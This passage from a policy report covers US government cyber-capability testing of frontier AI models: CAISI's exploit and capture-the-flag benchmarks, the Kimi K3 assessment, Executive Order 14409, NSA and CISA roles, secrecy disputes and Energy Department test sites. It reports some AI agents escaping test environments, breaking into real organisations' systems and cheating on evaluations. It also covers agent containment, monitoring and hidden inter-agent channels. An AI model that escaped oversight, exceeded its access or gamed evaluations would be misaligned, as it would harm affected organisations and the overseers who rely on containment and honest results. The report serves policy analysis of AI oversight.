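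The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, meaning computers and rooms approved for secret information. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, which leaves open how much of it happens. CAISI's mandate gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so another agency would presumably lead the classified ones. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part. A sector test that used a utility's real network plans would probably need a classified environment.

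CAISI's tests do not necessarily influence government decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. CAISI appears to have tested the withdrawn technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Transformer also noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI reports to developers in confidence and they may choose not to mention its findings.

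### Two benchmarks

The fullest public account of how CAISI tests hacking ability is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI based the model's hacking score mainly on two benchmarks.

ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed, uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attackers do something similar when they study a new patch and target people who haven't installed it. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find an unknown flaw.

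ExploitBench gives a model credit for each stage of a successful attack on a browser. The attacker first reaches the faulty code and crashes the program, then reads and writes memory that should be out of bounds, then takes control of what the program does next, and finally runs code of its own choosing. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, gives the attacker control of the target. The benchmark divides the sequence into 16 flags, and the score is the percentage of available flags that the model captures.

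CTF-Archive is CAISI's selection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed. A model's score is the percentage it solves.

| Model | ExploitBench (% of flags) | CTF-Archive (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI ran the three American models without their outer filters but left in place the refusals that developers train into the models. It did the same with GLM-5.2, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those refusals too. The figures for all four are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum.

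The budget has a similar effect. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and one million "weighted" tokens for each puzzle. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including text the model rereads, adds another 0.02. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 13.5 million, one million of them new, would reach the limit (500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000). A model can therefore process more than one million actual tokens, but CAISI's limit is probably still well below the 50 million tokens that AISI allows on its expert puzzles.

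CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers used published tricks for evading refusals. It did not refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks but include no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 might well also help an attacker who described an intrusion into a utility's control system as routine engineering.

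### Turning points into odds

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then calculates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Among models that attempt the same tasks, the ranking depends only on how many tasks each one solves. Task difficulties affect the ranking when models have attempted different tasks. They also let CAISI estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a sample of it, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hacking scores also draw on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which lets CAISI place models from different years on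 one chart.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). A gap in ability between two models therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its charts as chess ratings do, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10 and a lead of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400).

| Lead in points | Odds multiplied by | Where the weaker model solves 20%, the stronger solves | Where the weaker model solves 90%, the stronger solves |
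|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.006 | 20.1% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 31% | 94% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 44% | 97% |
| 400 | 10 | 71% | 99% |

Each point therefore raises the odds of success by about 0.6%, which is far too little to notice. A 200-point lead more than doubles the success rate on a hard task but barely changes it on an easy one. To work out what such a lead would mean for an attack on a substation, a government first has to know how hard that attack is for current models, which can't be estimated from CAISI's public benchmarks.

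The method also assumes that hacking ability is a single quantity, so the gap between two models is the same whatever the task. CAISI chose this version for its simplicity and reports that it predicts results well. However, the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fit the assumption poorly. On CTF-Archive, their success rates correspond to odds of 0.94 and 2.39, a gap of about 160 points. On ExploitBench, the same calculation gives about 20 points. Both figures are rough, because they treat all the tasks in a benchmark as equally hard and count flags as separate tasks. Even so, the two models are far apart at puzzles and almost level at attacking a browser, although both benchmarks consist of ordinary software security work. Attacks on payment ledgers and turbine controllers differ much more from either benchmark. Zhou and colleagues got uneven results across makes of controller, which suggests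 that a single score would predict industrial attacks poorly.

None of this measures uplift, though CAISI may be moving towards studies that do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide that CAISI published on 24 November 2026, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A week is very fast for a government test, and the institutes met that schedule by running only a small selection of their evaluations.

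| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 achieved code execution in none of its 41 attempts, while the strongest American models achieved it on 49% of tasks. The difference is too large to be luck, because by the Wilson method Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 9%. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the full benchmark because it collected flags for the earlier stages, so that score should not be read as the share of attacks it could complete.

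Small differences in scores are less reliable than large ones. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report from the same month gives it 21.4%. The institutes do not explain the discrepancy, which may be due to a change in the set-up. A gap of two or three points between models in separate reports could easily have the same cause.

On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated office network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though it could not finish a single browser attack. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a foothold. Intruders often move through office networks using stolen passwords and badly configured accounts, which requires no browser exploit. For hospitals in particular, whose systems are old and poorly separated, the network result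 is probably a more relevant warning than the browser result, and a government that relied on ExploitBench alone would have missed it.

The model's refusals did not stop any of this work. Besides getting through the institutes' own ranges, Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a third party's test environment onto the open internet. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited the report in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI has since published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which NIST lists in its AI news.

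### The search for sector-specific work

CAISI's public hacking tests cover a browser component, puzzles and, through an AISI range, an office network. They give a reasonable picture of how well a model could break into the ordinary computers that every bank, hospital and power company has, but none includes a payment system, a medical device or an industrial controller. The published Kimi K3 results do not include Cooling Tower, the AISI range with industrial controls.

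CAISI's projects in health and finance are meant to encourage AI adoption, not to test for cyber uplift. In March 2026 NIST was preparing online roundtables with the White House science office on what prevents healthcare, financial and education organisations from adopting AI. The roundtables were intended to produce a list of CAISI evaluations that would lower those barriers. A hospital might learn from such an evaluation whether an AI tool summarises patient notes accurately, but it would not learn whether a model could alter the notes from outside.

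The closest thing NIST has to a test environment for infrastructure is outside the Center. Under an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, NIST set up one centre for AI in manufacturing and another for AI in critical infrastructure. According to MITRE, they can use its AI laboratory and its CALDERA software, which automatically imitates an attacker's behaviour. In August NIST (2026) gave the centres two projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation. NIST and MITRE say the centres are meant to develop trustworthy AI and get American industry to use it. The equipment and skills could also be used to test what a frontier model can do to an industrial plant, but neither organisation has announced such tests.

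CAISI's work on chemistry shows how it might acquire a sector test without building one. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI under a research agreement. The agreement dates from February 2025, so the first benchmark took about 20 months to appear. Scale has run about 30 frontier models on the questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry, and that the company could easily do the same for other subjects. But Scale sells this kind of work, and writing questions is much easier than copying a hospital network. Still, CAISI could contract out a payments or grid range, just as AISI bought its ranges from SpecterOps.

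### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's best route to sector knowledge is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The government formed the taskforce in November 2024 to coordinate research and testing in fields including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members and says each will contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. The members are also supposed to work together to develop benchmarks, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

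NIST does not say which member supplies what. The second column of this table is an inference from the agencies' ordinary work.

| Member | What it could contribute to a sector test |
|---|---|
| CAISI (chair) | Agreements with developers, early access to models, general benchmarks |
| Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Skilled attackers, intelligence on foreign hackers, classified computers |
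| Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories | Power engineers, industrial equipment, classified research facilities |
| Department of Homeland Security, including CISA | Knowledge of past incidents, contacts with infrastructure operators |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Medical and biological expertise |

On paper, this combination meets most of the requirements for an energy test. CAISI has the models, the laboratories have the equipment, and the NSA has people who know how to attack it. The combination is poorly suited to a health test because the NIH, which funds and conducts medical research, can help judge biological risks but doesn't oversee the security of hospitals or infusion pumps. None of the founders represented finance. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The Treasury could be one of the newer ones, but NIST has not named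 them.

Membership is also weak evidence of how much an agency does. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined, it named two representatives, an applied research psychologist and the head of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). It said they would help identify a model's risks before release. The announcement did not mention power systems, although the laboratory may have brought in other staff since.

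In its March slides, NIST listed passing findings to "key partners" in the national security community as one of the taskforce's goals. Its results would therefore normally go to other agencies rather than to the public. There is no public evidence that TRAINS has tested a model against a copy of a bank, hospital or grid, but it could have done so without telling anyone outside government.

### The reported halt to publication

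CAISI became even harder to judge from its publications in June 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. The order assigned other agencies to build a classified hacking benchmark, and some officials complained that it had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. CAISI would keep testing models internally during the pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

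Later accounts add some support but no official confirmation. The White House gave the *Journal* a general statement about many agencies contributing to its AI policy, which did not address the instruction. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross asking that CAISI be allowed to publish again, but his letter refers only to "reports" of a halt (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna's August letter also cites the *Journal* and other press coverage. Transformer states the halt as a fact, and two of its own sources said that testing continued. The instruction probably existed, since a major newspaper reported it in detail and nobody in government has publicly denied it, but its exact terms are unknown.

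CAISI then published two assessments within weeks. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but it includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the public version dates from then or later. The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. Any halt for Chinese models therefore ended within about six weeks.

The most likely explanation is that officials made an exception for Chinese models or lifted the pause for them first. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, and reports that show these models trailing American ones suit its policy. The restriction can't have covered every figure about American models, because the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison. But CAISI's publications may have become narrower. Khanna complained that it no longer reported on propaganda and censorship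 in Chinese models, which it had covered for DeepSeek, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

The pattern since then is consistent with a lasting restriction on American models. NIST's list of AI news up to December 2026 includes no separate CAISI assessment of an American model, even though OpenAI and Anthropic released several stronger models in the autumn and AISI published detailed results on two of them. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report. If CAISI has tested the autumn models against industrial or financial systems, it probably did so with TRAINS members in a classified setting and gave the findings to the developers and other agencies.

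## The NSA, CISA and the classified US benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in American model testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps defend military networks. The order also gives a role to CISA, the civilian agency that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had cited a *Washington Post* report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. The White House's plans already seemed to favour the spy agencies.

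### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the system. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). By 1 August they had to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works roughly like this:

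1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before handing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of general release.
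4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

The 30 days in the order's text run up to the date when trusted partners get the model. News coverage often describes them as the period before public release, which may come later. The government could keep testing between the two dates if the developer agreed.

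Developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not rely on it to challenge the decision. In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a developer that refuses would probably be designated only after release.

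Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The disclaimer stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section but does not remove powers they hold under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that some coverage describes. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a non-profit that wants the government's rules made public, worldwide access to two models stopped within ninety minutes, and nobody had used that authority to control access to an AI model before. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by December the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which it does not name. Participation is formally voluntary, but these actions give developers a strong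 reason to cooperate, which helps the testers because they need early access.

### What 30 days allows

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying their releases.

The change makes little difference to automated tests, since AISI finished GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network in four days. But that network took five months to build, so testers would need to have a copy of a bank's or hospital's network ready before they received the model.

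The 30-day window would limit an uplift trial on physical equipment much more. Suppose the invented electricity distributor has one hardware rig, and a different specialist uses it each working day. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, enough to test ten people with the model and ten without. By the formula used earlier, a trial of that size can reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 20% only if the rate reaches about 80%. Ninety days contain about 64 working days, enough for 32 people in each group, which lowers that threshold to about 53%. A second rig would help, but agencies working within the 30-day window will probably still rely on capability evaluations and expert judgement.

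Money is another constraint, because the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark, or which organisation should do that work. The analysis also warned of gaps in coverage if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

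### Which sectors have a seat

The order gives the agencies quite different amounts of influence over the design of the benchmark and over decisions about individual models.

| Body | Benchmark and framework | Decision on a particular model | Sector it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Builds | Not named | Finance |
| NSA | Builds | Decides | None of the three |
| CISA | Builds | Consulted | Coordinates the sector agencies |
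| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted | None |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted | None |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | Not named | None of the three |
| Energy Department | Not named | Not named | Energy |
| Health and Human Services | Not named | Not named | Healthcare |

The Treasury therefore has a say in the benchmark's design, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a given model. Commerce is only consulted on the design, although its testing office, CAISI, had the most public experience with frontier models. The energy and health departments can take part as "other agencies, as appropriate", but nobody has to invite them.

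Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that does name the Secretary of Energy. It directs the Energy and Defense departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. The work is meant to protect AI from attackers, not to find out what AI could do to a power grid, but it gives the Energy Department and the NSA a reason to work together.

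All this suggests that the benchmark is mostly or entirely generic. It measures general hacking ability, and its main output is a threshold. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as organisations that CISA should help to obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The deadline is further evidence, because sixty days is too short to build a realistic hospital or grid network from nothing. Any sector content in the first version therefore probably came from ranges that an agency already owned. The order requires the agencies to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, and they may have added more sector content since August.

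A generic benchmark is probably good enough for the NSA director's decision, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software on a large scale needs attention whichever industry an attacker targets. Such a benchmark would be much less useful to the energy and health departments.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies.

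People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they prefer to review a version close to release.

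Some of the reported terms would help a tester. A locked copy with access logs reduces the risk that a developer changes the model during a study. A near-final version is also a better guide to what the public will get, since AISI's estimates for Mythos Preview shifted when it tested a later checkpoint. But the developer has little time to fix a problem found a month before launch. The reported terms also leave unclear whether the government gets a version without filters, which CAISI often received under its own agreements.

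The framework excludes open-weight models for now. Officials told companies they might add them later, according to the Daily Signal. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting American open-source AI at a security conference on the day the companies heard about the exclusion. Agencies can test open-weight models after release without a framework, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then the developer can't withdraw them, so testing before release would be especially useful for these models.

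In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported another worry among some open-weight developers, that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Others expect the exclusion to help companies that are trying to catch up, because they will face fewer obstacles.

### What the NSA can do

The NSA almost certainly has the skilled attackers and clearances that a sector test needs. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work on its compound at Fort Meade in Maryland, where much of the world's most advanced code-breaking happens. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so for testing in general VandeHei goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. The claim is more plausible for tests that draw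 on secret methods of attack.

The NSA also has a unit suited to the work, the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone announced the center in 2023, and it brought together the agency's work on AI and security. It is the NSA's focal point for best practices, risk frameworks and "evaluation methodology", according to a 2024 article on an Air Force website. This official remit doesn't show how many models the center has tested or how well.

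There is firmer evidence that the NSA has tried out frontier models for its own purposes. On 30 April, according to Claw Times, Bloomberg reported that the agency was comparing Anthropic's Mythos with its existing tools and research methods to see whether the model could flag weaknesses faster. This comes close to measuring uplift, because it compares the model with what experts can already do without it. In August the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and assessing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises that report.

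Neither report shows how much Mythos would help an ordinary criminal. NSA analysts have secret tools and years of training, so they may gain less from a model than a ransomware gang would. They may also gain more, because an expert can recognise a promising lead that a novice would ignore. To measure the risk to hospitals, a government would have to test the model with people who resemble the attackers hospitals face.

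"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference on 27 August. He did not name any companies or confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Running a copy for a secret sector test would require enough computing power on a classified network. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June.

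When Kosiba spoke, there was no public proof that companies were supplying models through the new programme. A letter that the government sent to Protect Democracy in October provided some. It listed 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them as identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". Officials were therefore clearing partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework, probably for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, whose distribution the government was limiting at the time. The records show that the trusted-partner part of the system was in use, but not that the NSA had run the benchmark on those models, and the benchmark may not have existed yet in June.

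VandeHei gives the clearest recent picture of the NSA's influence. He reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. Developers evidently take sensitive findings to the NSA, and it can act on them quickly. But the encryption case is not evidence of the agency's own testing, because the companies found the problem themselves.

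Several facts that matter for a sector test can't be established from outside government:

- whether the benchmark includes any industrial controllers, payment systems or medical devices
- whether the agencies compare people working with and without a model, or test only the model
- whether they switch the developers' filters off, and how large a token budget they allow
- how many NSA staff do this work, and how much classified computing power they have for it
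- which models have passed the threshold, and by how much.

The NSA may well have good answers to all of these questions. It is the American body most likely to have secret testing capacity, and its silence is normal for an intelligence agency.

### What CISA can do

CISA knows the sectors well because it advises operators and learns from the attacks they report. It could tell benchmark designers which old systems hospitals still run, or how an intruder usually gets from a utility's office network to its controllers. The order lets it contribute this knowledge both when the agencies build the benchmark and when the NSA's director decides about a model.

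Before the staff cuts of 2025, CISA also ran the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a set of small working industrial systems where visitors could see what a cyberattack does to physical machinery. It held hands-on courses at the Idaho National Laboratory as well. A tester could adapt such equipment for a frontier model, though owning it is not evidence that CISA has done so. This would require software that connects the model to the controllers safely and a way to reset the machinery after each run.

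Staffing is a more serious doubt. CISA began 2025 with roughly 3,300 employees and lost about a third of them that year. In June 2026 the order gave it more work but no new money. CISA had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and to expand services that support AI-based defence. The order also directs the government's personnel office to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, which might help in time.

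Public information about the programme suggests that CISA relies on others to run the tests. The companies took their encryption findings to the NSA and CAISI, and Kosiba has described the NSA's own talks with developers. This is weak evidence, because the reviews involve officials from several agencies, possibly including CISA. CISA could still support the tests by helping to design a realistic utility network and explaining the results to operators, while the NSA or CAISI handled the model.

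### Guidance on safe test environments

In October 2026 CISA, the NSA and CAISI, by then under its new name, issued voluntary joint guidance on how to keep AI agents within the test environment. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into real organisations' systems during tests over the summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on the subject.

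The agencies recommend technical barriers at each layer of the test system, from the software that runs the agent to the wider network. Outside monitoring tools should check whether a model tries to access anything it is not supposed to have. Staff should also search the environment for hidden channels that agents could use to leave messages for each other. Companies should have a policy on when to shut down a test or a model, and senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

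The agencies caution against leaving the supervision to other AI systems, and their guidance calls for humans as well as AI systems to probe the controls before anyone uses them. But AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their test models, as Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that month. People cannot read all the data that the tests generate.

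The most important advice for a sector test is to let AI systems attack only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. This practically rules out working hospital and utility networks, so the tester has to pay for a copy of the network. AISI's incident in July shows why the copy is worth the cost.

In their guidance for AI companies, the agencies also ask them to let independent auditors check their controls. The public can't tell whether the government's own classified tests meet the same standard.

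### The lawsuit over disclosure

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark or its thresholds.

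In September the government sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as the commentator Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, put it. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite that agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal). The records come to 60 pages:

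| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, confidential business information |

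The first ground, the national security exemption, covers only properly classified information, and the government now argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said on 3 August, when he or she defended the decision not to publish by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

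### Secrecy and outside checking

Officials have also justified the secrecy by telling companies that the framework would keep changing and by saying that the trusted-partner messages draw on confidential customer lists.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark itself. Hickok (2026) is highly critical of the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Publishing the tasks would also let developers train their models on them, and a high score would then mean little. The case for secrecy is stronger still for tests of finance, health and energy systems, because an attacker could use a realistic test as a plan.

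Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, and mistakes are common in this field. Readers could allow for the cheating in AISI's evaluations, the router error in Zero Energy and the mismatched scores for GLM-5.2 because they could see them. If the classified benchmark has a similar fault, only the people who built it and a few colleagues with security clearance could notice, and the NSA's director may clear or delay a model based on a wrong score.

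Outsiders also can't tell what the government leaves untested. The operator of a hospital network might reasonably assume that federal testers had checked new models against medical systems, when they may not have. Protect Democracy similarly points out that independent evaluators studying the summer's escapes cannot know whether the government's review looks for such behaviour. Outsiders would usually find out through an unclassified summary to Congress or the government's auditors, but Hickok notes that the order provides for no such summary and gives the auditors no role.

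Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Allen (2026), writing for the plaintiff in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, cites the administration's past retaliation against AI companies. The NSA has its own interest, because it wants these models for its work and its director decides which of them count as dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the job to civilians, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would be more open, but it would still need the NSA's expertise for the most sensitive tests.

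The government has a much weaker case for hiding the framework than for hiding the benchmark. Seven pages on how a company submits a model, who may handle it and how long the review lasts would do little to help an attacker. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

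The agencies could also state, without giving away the tasks, how many models they have reviewed, whether they switched the filters off, and whether any test included a payment system, a medical device or an industrial controller. AISI already releases more than this about its own ranges. Even a yes or no on sector coverage could point attackers towards a gap. But hospitals and utilities would learn whether they had to arrange their own tests, which is probably more useful to them than the hint would be to an attacker.

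## Energy: the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories

Executive Order 14409 does not guarantee the Department of Energy a role in building the classified benchmark, but the department owns some of the country's most realistic sites for testing attacks on a power grid. One of its 17 national laboratories runs its own high-voltage network, and another can simulate a whole utility in software. A third has tested Anthropic's Claude on a small working model of a water plant.

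### Why energy may have the best test sites

Testing whether an attack would wreck a breaker requires a breaker that nobody else relies on. The Energy Department has its own equipment, partly because of its nuclear work, whereas payment systems and hospital scanners mostly belong to private organisations that use them all day. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) occupies 890 square miles of desert where engineers have built and tested 52 reactors, and a site of that size needs its own power system. Researchers can isolate a section of that system and stage an attack on it without blacking out a town.

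Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside bodies run under long-term government sponsorship. Tudor (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, told Congress that federal rules governing the laboratories are meant to keep their work objective. Tudor heads INL's national security directorate and so has an interest in presenting the laboratories well. Still, a manufacturer is more likely to lend its controllers to a laboratory that sells none than to a competitor or an AI company.

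Energy's lead is only a lead in what the public can see. The NSA and the armed forces may own comparable sites in secret.

### The main sites

INL has the largest equipment. According to INL's catalogue, its network includes eleven substations, a control centre and 78 miles of transmission line at 138 kilovolts, a common voltage for moving power across a region. Engineers reserve 16.5 miles of 138-kilovolt line for full-scale experiments on equipment such as transformers, generators and circuit breakers. They can also run the kinds of lower-voltage circuits that supply homes and businesses. INL's *A decade in the making, Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid* (2022) reports that the upgraded test grid cost nearly $40 million and took almost ten years from design to completion. In July 2021 the researchers used the grid for a full-scale cybersecurity experiment with a mobile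 substation and protective relays, the devices that detect a fault and trip a breaker.

Nearly 900 people work in Tudor's directorate, though far from all of them work on attacking control systems. INL's *Operational Technology Cybersecurity* describes teams that combine power engineers, control-system experts and security analysts, and a control-system laboratory that outside researchers can use remotely. INL also leads CyTRICS, a programme in which several laboratories examine the hardware and software that energy companies buy. Lusk (2026) describes INL's simulator for nuclear plants, in which staged cyberattacks enable a physical break-in, in *How Hollywood-style ‘break in’ rooms are securing the future of nuclear*.

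Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) works at a much smaller scale. It is one of two laboratories that operate the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, CISA's set of working models of industrial facilities. PNNL's *Wastewater Treatment Platform* lists four of them: a hydroelectric dam, a water treatment system, a seaport and a wastewater plant. Only the dam represents electricity generation. The models fit in a training room, and a photograph of a course for plant operators (PNNL, 2024) shows a model water plant with two tall glass cylinders. The cylinders hold real water, so an attack can have a physical effect.

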